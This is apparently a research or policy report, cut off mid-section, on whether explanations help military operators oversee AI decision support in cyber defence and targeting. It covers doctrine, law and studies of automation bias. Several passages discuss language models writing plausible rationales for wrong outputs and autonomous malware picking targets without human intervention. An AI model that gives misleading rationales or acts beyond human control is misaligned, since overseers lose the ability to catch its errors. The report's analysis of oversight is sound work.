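# Explainable AI for military operators: can explanations support cyber and targeting decisions?

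## The decisions, the operators and the kinds of explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is AI research that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to people. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the term to the expert systems of half a century ago and attribute its revival to the spread of machine-learning models too complex for anyone to understand. Armed forces now use AI to sort alerts about intrusions into their networks, plan the defence of those networks and propose targets, on the assumption that a person decides what to do with the result. This report calls that person the operator, who may be a cyber analyst, a planner, a targeting officer or a commander. An explanation is information that comes with an AI output to show why the system produced it or what it is based on. Its value for oversight depends on whether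 it helps the operator notice that an output is wrong.

Decision-support systems are software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options for operators. Militaries have had them for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows a fixed formula and returns the same answer for the same input, so anyone can check it by hand. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. The three researchers are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases it appears to weaken it.

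### The targeting cycle

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines targeting as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* divides this process into six phases, and the US doctrine has the same six under almost the same names.

1. The commander sets objectives and identifies the approved sets of targets that could serve them. The result is the targeting annex of the operation plan.
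2. Staff develop targets. They study the adversary as a system, work down to single facilities, people, organisations, virtual entities or pieces of equipment, and consult legal advisers. A validation board then decides which of these go on the target lists. Protected entities go on a no-strike list.
3. Analysts match each validated target with a weapon or some other means, estimate the collateral damage and draft a prioritised list.
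4. The commander approves the list, cancels engagements where necessary and assigns targets to forces.
5. Units plan and carry out the missions, with a last check of the target's identity.
6. Staff assess whether the action had the desired effect and whether to do more.

In practice the phases overlap and repeat. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) examine where AI advice enters the process. They judge its use in setting the commander's goals to be more an aspiration than current practice, though AI-assisted wargames may shape those goals indirectly. Most reported uses come in later phases. During target development, a system can nominate people whose recorded behaviour resembles that of known suspects, and rank the nominations. Language models can help plan an attack or choose a munition. During execution,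 AI can track a target's location, and afterwards it can estimate the damage.

Early errors cause the most difficulty. If the validation board accepts a wrong nomination, the crew that flies the mission receives an approved target and may no longer see the AI's score. The board therefore needs the explanation when it decides whether to validate the target.

Operators do not always have long to decide. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about and can schedule, while dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up or change during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. An officer can read the intelligence reports behind a nomination if there is a week to decide, but may read only one line on a screen if there are ten minutes.

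Blanchard and Bruun contrast decision-support systems with autonomous weapons, which attack a civilian they mistake for a combatant unless something intervenes. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake does harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it, so the safeguard is the operator's ability to challenge, correct or ignore that output.

### Cyber operations and the people who run them

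NATO's *AJP-3.20*, the alliance's doctrine for cyberspace operations, distinguishes defensive operations, which preserve the alliance's freedom to act in cyberspace, from offensive operations, which project power there to achieve military objectives. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, gives examples of both. Defenders close a router port that an intruder is using, or block malicious software that is sending signals out of the network. They may also act outside their own network, for example against a large group of hijacked computers. Offensive teams gain access to an adversary's systems, and some of their attacks can cause physical damage. The Pentagon counts a third mission, the routine work of configuring and securing its networks against threats in general.

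Defensive and offensive operations pose different problems for the operator. A defender starts from an event on a network that colleagues run and can inspect, whereas an offensive planner starts from an objective and must reason about somebody else's system from partial intelligence. Offensive operations also pass through the targeting cycle, and within NATO the member states supply the means and keep control of them. A nation must hand over enough information for a legal review, but NATO concedes that its own staff may have limited insight into how the nation developed such a target, and an interface cannot explain information that the nation withholds.

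Much defensive work falls to a security operations centre, a team that monitors networks and decides which alerts are real attacks. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes it as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Its main daily task is triage, the first sorting of alerts into true, false and urgent. *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a group of language-model agents for triage, describes extreme alert volumes and high rates of false positives. It cites the breach of the American retailer Target, where warnings from a security product were missed among the many other alerts. Some existing tools learn from analysts' past actions, close alerts that look harmless and pass on the critical ones.

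*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys 87 core studies and arranges the work in four stages: filtering, triage, correlation (linking related alerts) and assistance from generative AI. If the filter discards an alert, the analyst never sees it, and explanations of the remaining alerts cannot recover it.

Cyber protection teams are military units that defend the US Defense Department's networks, protect priority missions and prepare cyber forces for combat (US Congressional Research Service, 2020). One National Guard team has 38 members and a recall time of four hours. *Integrating Cyber Protection Teams Into Training Exercises* (Erickson, 2025) describes what such a team did when an army division asked for help with a simulated attack. The team surveyed the network, identified its most important parts, found the weaknesses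 the attacker had exploited and worked out the enemy's most likely and most dangerous next moves. It then briefed the division's network staff, so it had to understand its own findings and defend them to people who had not done the analysis.

Hull (2026), in *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training*, reports that the team has already used Google's Gemini in an exercise to structure planning problems, organise technical data and speed up its risk and defence plans. Soldiers reviewed every output, but Hull does not say how many errors they found, so it is hard to know how much the review achieved.

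### Why cyber recommendations are hard to check

Speed makes some cyber decisions difficult. NATO notes that an action in cyberspace can have digital effects in several distant countries within milliseconds, and a defender may get no warning. But an offensive operation against a complex system can take longer to prepare than an attack with conventional weapons, so its planners may have time for checks that an analyst has to skip during an intrusion.

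The same event can also be innocent or hostile depending on facts that the AI lacks. An administrator's account might log in to a server at three in the morning from an unfamiliar machine because a thief has stolen the password, or because an engineer is doing approved maintenance on a borrowed laptop. The login record looks the same in both cases. Attackers exploit this ambiguity by masking their identities, working through proxies and operating under false flags. NATO warns that digital information alone will not settle who is responsible.

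The effects of a cyber operation can spread beyond its target because military, civilian and commercial networks depend on one another. A change to one router or web page can cascade to many places, whether or not the operator intended it. A planner who has correctly identified a military server may still not know which hospital or power company relies on the same equipment. NATO's targeting doctrine describes the methods for estimating collateral damage in cyberspace as "nascent" and identifies the spread of effects through connected systems as the key risk. It calls for advice from cyber specialists who understand the capability in use. An AI recommendation to attack such a system could identify the target correctly but misjudge the effects on connected systems.

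### Five kinds of explanation

Suppose an operator sees the 3 a.m. login and the AI labels it an attack, but it is actually approved maintenance.

- Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The screen might show that the hour counted most and the unfamiliar machine second. SHAP and LIME are the common methods for estimating these scores.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for another output. Here it might be that the same login at ten in the morning would have counted as harmless.
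- Confidence is a number or a word for how likely the output is to be right, say 87 per cent. It is useful only if the system is well calibrated, so that of all the alerts with this score about 87 in 100 really are attacks.
- Source data are the reports, images or logs on which the recommendation rests. In this case they are the login records, which the analyst can compare with the maintenance schedule.
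- A rationale is an account in ordinary language, now usually the work of a language model. It might read that the account has never used this machine before and that the timing fits a stolen password.

These explanations differ in how well they help an analyst catch the mistake. The attribution and the counterfactual both show that the hour drove the result, which gives an analyst who knows about the night shift grounds for doubt. The confidence figure gives no reason for the result, though a low one may prompt a closer look. The analyst can find the answer in the source data, but this takes time. The rationale is the quickest to read and is sensible, but it supports the wrong conclusion.

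Some people would not count all five as explanations. Liao and Varshney note that the term can be used narrowly, for how the model works, or broadly, to include its training data, performance and uncertainty as well. They prefer the broad sense for practical applications because users ask about all these things. For military operators, there is a strong case for also including the source data, since an officer who must approve a strike needs to know about the target building as well as the model.

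### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

"Why did the system recommend this?" can be a question about causes (what in the data and the model produced the output) or about reasons (whether the facts support acting on it). For example, an image classifier might label a lorry as a rocket launcher because of the shape of its tarpaulin. A display that highlights the tarpaulin would explain the model correctly but would not justify an attack. A paragraph about rocket fire from the same road might justify a closer look, even if it had no connection with what the classifier computed.

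Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Many popular methods approximate a complex model after the fact, and Liao and Varshney warn that such approximations leave out some cases and may misdescribe the computation. They still see uses for explanations that translate a model's behaviour into human terms, for readers who want a sense of whether a prediction is valid. That defence is reasonable when the translation is accurate enough for the task, but it is weaker when the operator must find the model's mistakes, because an unfaithful explanation can present a sound reason for an output that was based on a bad one.

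*On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2022) repeats a remark by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, that explanations are "stories about decisions". Maathuis's own definition of military cyber XAI covers both questions, because it includes reasons and facts for a system's mechanism, its decisions and its results. One example is an AI that judges whether the expected collateral damage of a cyber attack is proportionate to its military advantage. A commander who asks why the answer was "disproportionate" needs the expected damage, the expected advantage and the evidence for each, so a list of influential variables will probably not be enough.

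### What good oversight looks like

Oversight is a person's actual ability to notice, question and stop a wrong AI recommendation. It requires formal authority to reject the recommendation, but that authority is not enough. When the operator must either accept or reject a recommendation, which may be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
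| AI advice is right | Correct decision | Mistake: algorithm aversion |
| AI advice is wrong | Mistake: automation bias | Correct decision, error caught |

Automation bias means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. Blanchard and Bruun define it by the attitude behind the behaviour, which is greater confidence in the machine's output than in one's own critical thinking. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an AI's advice when it is right, or trusting it less than the same advice from a person. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

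Missed attacks and false alarms both do harm, and more human review does not always help. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a centre whose software detects 98.4 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 14.3 per cent of harmless cases. If analysts review every alert, the false alarms that lead to action fall to 0.7 per cent, but detection also falls, to 88.5 per cent, because the modelled analysts recognise only nine real attacks in ten. These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of people at work, but they show that a reviewer who discards true alerts can leave a network less safe.

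An invented case shows how explanations can replace one of the two mistakes with the other. An AI gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and the same operator judges them with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70 | 85 |
| Right advice rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 7 | 3 |
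| All advice accepted | 73 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 77 | 88 |

Accuracy rises from 77 to 88 per cent and acceptance from 73 to 92 per cent, but the operator now catches only three of the system's ten errors, down from seven. A developer could still truthfully announce that explanations had improved decisions and increased use of the system.

With explanations, the operator is also worse at telling good advice from bad. Without them, the operator accepts 78 per cent of right advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice, a gap of 48 percentage points. With them, the rates are 94 and 70 per cent, a gap of 24 points. The apparent improvement in judgement is mostly a greater willingness to agree. An operator who accepted everything without reading it would make 90 correct decisions, more than in either column, but would catch no errors.

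Whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let accepting a wrong recommendation do *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The total harm is then 20 + 3*k* without explanations and 5 + 7*k* with them, so explanations increase the total harm when *k* exceeds 3.75. In the triage of routine alerts, *k* may well be below that, since ignoring a real intrusion can do serious damage and investigating a false one takes an hour. In an attack on a building that may have people in it, *k* is very unlikely to be that low.

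### What different kinds of evidence can show

Filling in the table requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. This is easy in experiments, because the researchers plant the errors. With civilian volunteers, they can also recruit large numbers and assign explanations at random, which is the best way to isolate the effect of an explanation on reliance. But these volunteers lack operators' expertise, and their decisions have no real consequences. Studies with working cyber analysts include people with that expertise, though usually only a few. Experiments with soldiers and cadets add military training, but the setting is still a simulation.

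An experiment can differ considerably from real work even when the participants are professionals. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), fraud analysts reviewed transactions with AI help. One analyst said in an interview that the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were far fewer cases to get through in the time. The analysts also said that in their normal jobs managers keep telling them what to aim for. Both differences could change how carefully a person reads an explanation.

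Other evidence answers narrower questions. Legal texts, policies and doctrine show what institutions require of an operator, and argument can identify ways a safeguard could fail, but neither can show how often it does. Interviews and surveys show what operators want and distrust, but people may well like an explanation that misleads them, so their approval is poor evidence of better judgement. Computational tests, which need no human readers, can measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

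Reports from war describe decisions made under real stakes and time pressure, but they rarely have a comparison group, and much of the other information is secret. Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that without privileged access it is difficult to identify exactly what an AI system contributed to a particular use of force. Such reports can sometimes establish that people approved a wrong target, but it is much harder to find out whether a different explanation on the screen would have stopped those people.

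## What law and policy require, and whether operators need explanations at all

No treaty obliges armed forces to explain an AI recommendation to the officer who acts on it. National and allied policies call for "understanding" in general terms. The law of armed conflict requires more, because a commander can hardly carry out the duties it imposes without knowing why a target is on the list. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether this knowledge has to include how the AI reached its output.

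### What the policy documents require

NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles of responsible use. One of them, "Explainability and Traceability", requires AI systems to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that NATO recommitted to the principles when it revised the strategy but set no goals for explainability. The wording also leaves open who has to understand the system. A developer could arguably meet the requirement by giving engineers good documentation, even if the operator sees only a score.

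The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles have the same gap. The "traceable" principle requires "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its methods of operation. An auditor who reads the design records may count as relevant personnel, so the department can comply without explaining individual outputs to operators.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons. Its central standard, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon's interface must also be easy for trained operators to understand. The directive covers weapons, including some functions that cue or rank targets, but it excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it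 does not apply to an AI tool for planning an attack on a network.

This directive was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and is under revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 wording should be treated as provisional. The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor, NSM-25, and told agencies to align all their related policies with the new memorandum, which could affect the 2020 principles.

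NSPM-11 does not mention explainability. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is close to oversight, but corrective action can come too late to protect people, as when staff switch a system off after noticing a bad strike.

Some of the debate over rewriting the directive is about scope. CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes in *Defining Autonomy* that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. If the CSIS proposal were adopted, the directive's rules on testing and interfaces would cover more decision-support software.

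In the United Kingdom, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) has been the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI since November 2024. According to The Cove, its standard is "appropriate human oversight". JSP 936 implements a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means for them to do so. Because it covers outputs, the British policy is closer to the operator's problem than the American principles are.

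The international texts are weaker. The United States and a group of other states endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. Sullivan criticises it for leaving out explainability and covering only "methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation". The criticism is fair, although the declaration also commits states to train users in a system's capabilities and limits, partly to reduce automation bias. The REAIM summits, intergovernmental meetings on military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, went further on explainability. Under the *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in Seoul, relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what the AI produces.

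UN talks have dealt with lethal autonomous weapons since 2013. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) reproduces the November 2024 draft definition, which covers systems that identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". A program that recommends a target to an officer is outside that definition, even if the officer approves everything it recommends.

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but its rules for high-risk civilian systems are more specific than anything in the military texts. They require the people overseeing a system to be able to interpret its output correctly and to be aware of automation bias.

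| Document | Who must understand what | Does it bind? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021, kept in 2024) | Unspecified people; the application | Political commitment by allies | Validation, with no pass mark |
| US AI principles (2020) | Relevant personnel; the technology and its development | Internal policy | None |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023, rewrite ordered) | Trained operators; the weapon's interface | Yes, within the department | Realistic trials of the weapon |
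| NSPM-11 (2026) | No one in particular; staff must be able to monitor and correct | Yes, for US agencies | Orders standard test methods |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Relevant individuals; systems and outputs | Yes, within the ministry | Varies with the project |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Defence staff; design records. Users; capabilities and limits | No | Trials of the system |
| REAIM *Blueprint* (2024) | Relevant personnel; outputs | No | None |
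| UN draft definition (2024) | Leaves out decision support | No | None |

None of these texts specifies what share of wrong recommendations operators must catch. Some require trials, but the software can perform well in a trial even if operators approve its mistakes.

It is much clearer who takes the blame. A Pentagon official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". At the same time, the Pentagon has narrowed the limits that suppliers can set. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This leaves the operator as one of the few remaining safeguards. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful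 Human Control Problem* that an officer who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. Making operators responsible does not remove this incentive to follow the AI, particularly if they have no good way to check its advice.

### What the law requires a commander to know

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains the main treaty rules on attacks and binds the states that have ratified it. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic rules of distinction and proportionality as customary law. These rules are the same whether an AI, a scout or an informer identifies the target.

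Distinction means that combatants may attack only military objectives and must tell them apart from civilians and civilian objects. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires them to treat a person as a civilian. The hard cases are civilians who take a direct part in hostilities and lose their protection while they do so. Sullivan notes that, according to the US Navy's legal handbook, international law does not define direct participation, and the handbook relies on an "honest determination" from the available facts. Suppose an AI nominates a man as a target because his movements resemble those of known couriers. A taxi driver might move the same way. To make an honest determination, the commander needs to know that the nomination is based on the man's movements and whether any other evidence supports it.

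The proportionality rule prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. As Sullivan reports it, Canada requires the commander to have an "honest and reasonable expectation" of what the attack will contribute, and Germany holds that abstract calculation of military advantage is impossible. An AI may be able to estimate how many people are in a building, but the military value of destroying it depends on the rest of the campaign and can change within a day.

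Dorsey worries that numbers will replace this judgement. Armed forces already use a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a preset number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. If an AI produces a figure below the cut-off, staff may treat the matter as settled. But a strike that kills two civilians can still be excessive if it achieves almost nothing.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps that support the other two duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. They must also take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. A correct nomination can become wrong within days, so the commander needs to know the age of the information as well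 as its content.

The duties therefore require knowledge of the target, the people near it and the likely effects of the attack, but do not mention knowledge of the software. In practice the two can be hard to separate. Suppose the software counts active mobile phones and estimates that two civilians are in a building. If the power has been out for three days, the true number could be far higher. A commander who sees only the estimate has no reason to doubt it, but one who knows it comes from phones can send a drone to look. A one-sentence explanation of the estimate's source would help here, while a list of the model's most influential variables might not.

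### Offensive cyber operations

The law is less settled for cyber weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, think it reasonable to assume that most offensive cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where human rights law and other peacetime rules apply instead of the law of armed conflict.

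Within an armed conflict, the detailed rules on targeting apply only to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Traditionally, this means an act that can be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. States disagree about whether an operation that stops a server from working without physically damaging it qualifies, and about whether data count as an object.

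Pouw and Pijpers imagine two states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds and exploits several targets without human intervention, disabling military systems, and the effects spread to civilian systems with severe consequences for the population. State A regards this as an attack and must apply the rules on verification, proportionality and precautions. State B regards it as an ordinary military operation and does not consider itself bound by those rules, although the duty of constant care still applies. Both states would need the same facts to foresee the harm, but only State A accepts a legal duty to carry out all the checks. Pouw and Pijpers warn that this could encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold for an attack.

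An explanation of the AI cannot resolve this disagreement, which is about the meaning of "attack". But it could help with verification, which is unusually difficult in cyberspace because of proxies and shared infrastructure. A server has no military markings, and its function may change. A planner would want to see the evidence that links the server to a military unit, the date of that evidence, and the other systems that depend on the server. According to Pouw and Pijpers, commanders already have decision-support tools that collect data on such dependencies and model the effects of an attack.

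When the planner receives this information also matters. Pouw and Pijpers find that people generally remain involved during planning, but their oversight gets worse during target selection, execution and monitoring. Once malware is choosing its own next step in near real time, an explanation of that step will arrive after the malware has taken it. The planner's best chance to control the malware is earlier, when deciding which networks it may enter and when it must stop.

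Pouw and Pijpers attribute only some of these problems to AI. Vague legal terms and hidden ownership in cyberspace cause trouble without it, and opaque models also cause trouble in drone strikes. They consider the combination of opaque models with cyberspace's existing problems distinctive, and its effects dependent on the particular use.

### The argument from proportionality

Sullivan makes the legal case for explanations. A commander must weigh expected civilian harm against expected advantage, and states treat this as a matter of human judgement. If an AI has already done some of the weighing and the commander cannot see how, part of the judgement has moved into the software, and the commander may not know how much. It is also hard to verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection and how much weight each item had. Sullivan concludes that commanders who cannot interpret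 the AI's output cannot assess it by the standards the law sets.

The argument is convincing for a system that outputs a verdict, such as "strike proportionate", or a score for military advantage. Nobody could responsibly adopt either without knowing the grounds for it, much as a judge could not adopt a ruling without seeing the reasons behind it.

Sullivan's argument is less convincing for a system that only suggests where to look. Commanders have always received tips that they could not fully explain. If an anonymous caller reports weapons in a warehouse, staff can verify the target by watching the warehouse and seeing soldiers unload crates, even if they never learn how the caller found out. They could treat an opaque AI in the same way if they had independent evidence and enough time to examine it. Sullivan's argument thus establishes that commanders need the facts behind a recommendation,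 but not that they must understand the model's internal workings, except where the model's own weighing of those facts is part of the decision.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that even a very accurate system would need these checks, because accuracy is a statistic about many cases and does not predict the next one. If tests show that a system is right 99 times in 100, the commander still cannot tell from that figure whether the nomination on the screen is the wrong one. Their main example is the detection of nuclear missile launches, where less than 30 minutes usually pass between launch and impact and one rare false alarm could start a war.

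They also point out that a decision-maker may have to understand the reasons for an output in order to check it, and that this takes time, which advocates of explanation sometimes overlook. If an AI delivers its warning five minutes sooner than the old procedure but the officers need six minutes to check it, they have lost a minute. For military users, an explanation has to be quick to read as well as correct, or requiring one may defeat the purpose of using AI.

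### Wood's case for predictability

The philosopher Nathan Wood gives the most developed reply in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He accepts that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design a system and find its faults, but doubts that they do much for the people who use it in combat.

Wood begins with weapons that contain little or no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions. Soldiers use them responsibly because they know when the weapons work and when they do not, and they do not need to know why. He then considers AI systems that operate without supervision. No one reads an explanation during such a mission, and one written beforehand would have to cover every situation the system might encounter, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

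That leaves systems in which a person can intervene, the case that matters for decision support. Wood has several objections to relying on explanations in these systems.

- They can be wrong or empty. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which an image classifier looks at a picture of a dog. The heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" is almost the same as the heatmap of evidence for "transverse flute".
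- A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, while a complete one would take too long to read and might require an engineer's training.
- Commanders may come to believe that anyone can run an explainable system, and so give its operators less practice with it.
- Explainability may become a "check box" that makes a system look fit for use.

Wood wants dedicated handlers who train with one system over a long period, instead of explanations. He compares them to the handlers of combat dogs. Nobody can look into a dog's mind, but its handler knows how it will behave and can often see when it is about to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy has found food and one that means he is about to roll in filth. A stranger could not tell them apart, even with a written description of all six.

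Wood's historical example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and killed the 290 people aboard. He argues that the ship's combat system was not opaque in principle and that the cause was poor teamwork between people, machine and units. The case does show that a disaster can happen even when the system is transparent. But he quotes a passage that also attributes the incident to "a poor human–machine interface", which is what human-centred explanation is meant to improve. The case is therefore evidence against explaining algorithms for its own sake, but it doesn't show whether a better display would have helped the crew.

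The dog comparison has a more serious weakness. A dog's handler stands in the same street as the dog and can see the food on the pavement, but a targeting officer usually sees only what the interface shows. Suppose a system nominates 100 people and ten of the nominations are wrong. An experienced officer has learned that the system often fails when a phone has recently changed hands. Fifteen of the nominations involve such a phone, and six of those are wrong. By investigating the 15, the officer can catch six of the ten errors without knowing how the model works internally, which supports Wood. However, the officer can pick out the 15 only if the interface includes the source data on when phones changed hands.

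Wood's scheme also needs stable systems and patient institutions. He assumes that armed forces act in good faith, set their systems to avoid false targets, and do not let them learn during deployment. But the White House wants national security staff to get the newest commercial models from several suppliers "without delay", so a handler who has spent a year learning one model's weaknesses may have to start again when another replaces it. The time available for each decision is also a problem. Press accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza, which Amoroso and colleagues discuss and Dorsey and Bo (2025) use as a case study in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, describe conditions very far from the patient partnership that Wood recommends.

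His warning about complacency is plausible, but it also applies to his own remedy, because a certificate of handler training could become a formality as easily as an explanation could.

### Situations that nobody tested

Wood concedes that an AI trained on many situations will still encounter new ones and may then act in new ways. He uses an example from Arthur Holland Michel's work for the UN's disarmament research institute, in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can know in advance what the drone will do because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood answers that the same is true of a soldier. He thinks the important question is whether we can predict what the system will do given a certain input.

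This is a good answer for inputs that resemble earlier ones, but it does not help with an input unlike anything in the tests, because the handler has no experience of how the system responds to it. The handler can then only notice that the situation is new and stop relying on the system. That may be possible on a foggy road or in front of an unfamiliar vehicle, but it is harder on a network, where a skilled intruder tries to make new activity look routine. Adversaries also search for inputs that a system handles badly. Amoroso and colleagues cite research on such inputs that found errors a human observer would be unlikely to make, so an operator's sense of what is difficult may be a poor guide to where the AI will fail.

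In a new situation, an explanation might help the operator more than predictability does if it showed that the output depended on something irrelevant, such as a tarpaulin or the time of day. But the method that produces the explanation may be as untested in that situation as the model is, and a language model can write a sensible rationale for a wrong answer. Predictability and explanation are both weakest in new situations, so the operator needs evidence that does not come from the AI.

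Stanislav Petrov had to decide without such evidence in September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. He judged it a false alarm. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, lists the reasons he gave: a real attack would hardly consist of five missiles, the system was too new to trust, the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and ground radars had not confirmed it. None of these reasons required an explanation of how the system had reached its conclusion. Two of them concerned its reliability, which fits Wood's view, and the absence of radar confirmation is the kind of independent check that verification requires. The case is limited evidence, since it is a single example and people remember it because he was right.

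### Whether people explain themselves any better

Molly Kovite, a lawyer with the American Red Cross and a US Army reservist, uses Petrov's story to argue that critics of opaque AI compare it with a transparency that humans do not have. Petrov gave reasons for his decision but also mentioned a "funny feeling" in his gut, and Kovite suspects that the feeling drove the decision more than the reasons did.

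She draws on psychology experiments. In one, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked to name a detergent. They gave reasons such as liking the box, and none mentioned the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women and then had to justify the choice, sometimes after the experimenter had secretly swapped the pictures. They noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and otherwise readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

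Kovite connects this with mistakes in war. In Afghanistan in 2011, US soldiers called in an air attack on what they took to be armed men building a fighting position. The supposed fighters were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had been attacked in that area every day of the previous week, and she thinks this made them see danger. An AI with honest explanations might have revealed such a bias so that someone could correct it.

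Kovite is right that human explanations are unreliable, and a fair comparison with AI has to account for this. Her conclusion about AI is weaker because it assumes accurate explanations. She wrote in 2019, before language models supplied most rationales. A rationale that a model composes after the fact may, like the human explanations she criticizes, be plausible but have little connection to the cause of the decision.

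The legal duties also depend less on introspection than her argument suggests. A commander has to make a reasonable decision based on the available information. Other people can check whether that information supports the attack, even if the commander is mistaken about his or her own motives. If an officer says "the drone saw them loading rockets", a lawyer can watch the video. People can check an AI's recommendation the same way if the system shows its sources.

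### Who has to show that oversight works

Sullivan, Wood and Kovite all rely on predictions about behaviour that they do not measure. Sullivan expects commanders with explanations to assess targets better, and Wood expects an experienced handler without explanations to outperform a newcomer who has them. Kovite hopes that AI explanations will make errors easier to correct. All three could be right in some settings, but legal reasoning cannot establish which settings or how large the effects would be. Compliance with a policy is no better evidence, because a ministry can document that "relevant individuals" understand a system without ever testing whether they reject a wrong recommendation.

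In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that a state should have to demonstrate, before deploying a decision-support system, that the people using it can still comply with the law. The state would have to test the model together with its data, interface, operators and command structure, at the speed of a real operation. Current evaluations of language models mostly examine the model alone in controlled conditions. US law has moved a little in this direction. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the defence authorisation act for 2026 calls for a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. A framework that assessed only the models would still not test whether operators can use them lawfully.

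Shoker and Dorsey cite a recent Pentagon report that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. They object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. Judging the assistant's effect on oversight would also require knowing how many errors in that information the staff caught with and without it.

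## What cyber operators need from an explanation: interviews, surveys and frameworks

Policy documents call for "appropriate" understanding without saying what it involves, so some researchers have asked the operators. For a US Army study, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) interactively working with humans* (2021), researchers held more than 20 interviews with members of cyber protection teams and others involved in their missions, read planning documents and observed the work. Interviewees repeatedly complained that the military had petabytes of potentially useful data and nobody had time to analyse them. In response, the researchers designed an AI "junior analyst" to help the planner who prepares a team's mission.

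### A junior analyst that has to answer questions

The junior analyst would search incident reports from the defended network and similar networks, along with databases of known vulnerabilities. It would compare its findings with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that known attackers use at each stage of an intrusion. It would then estimate who is already on the network and what they will probably do next, and advise what to harden or monitor.

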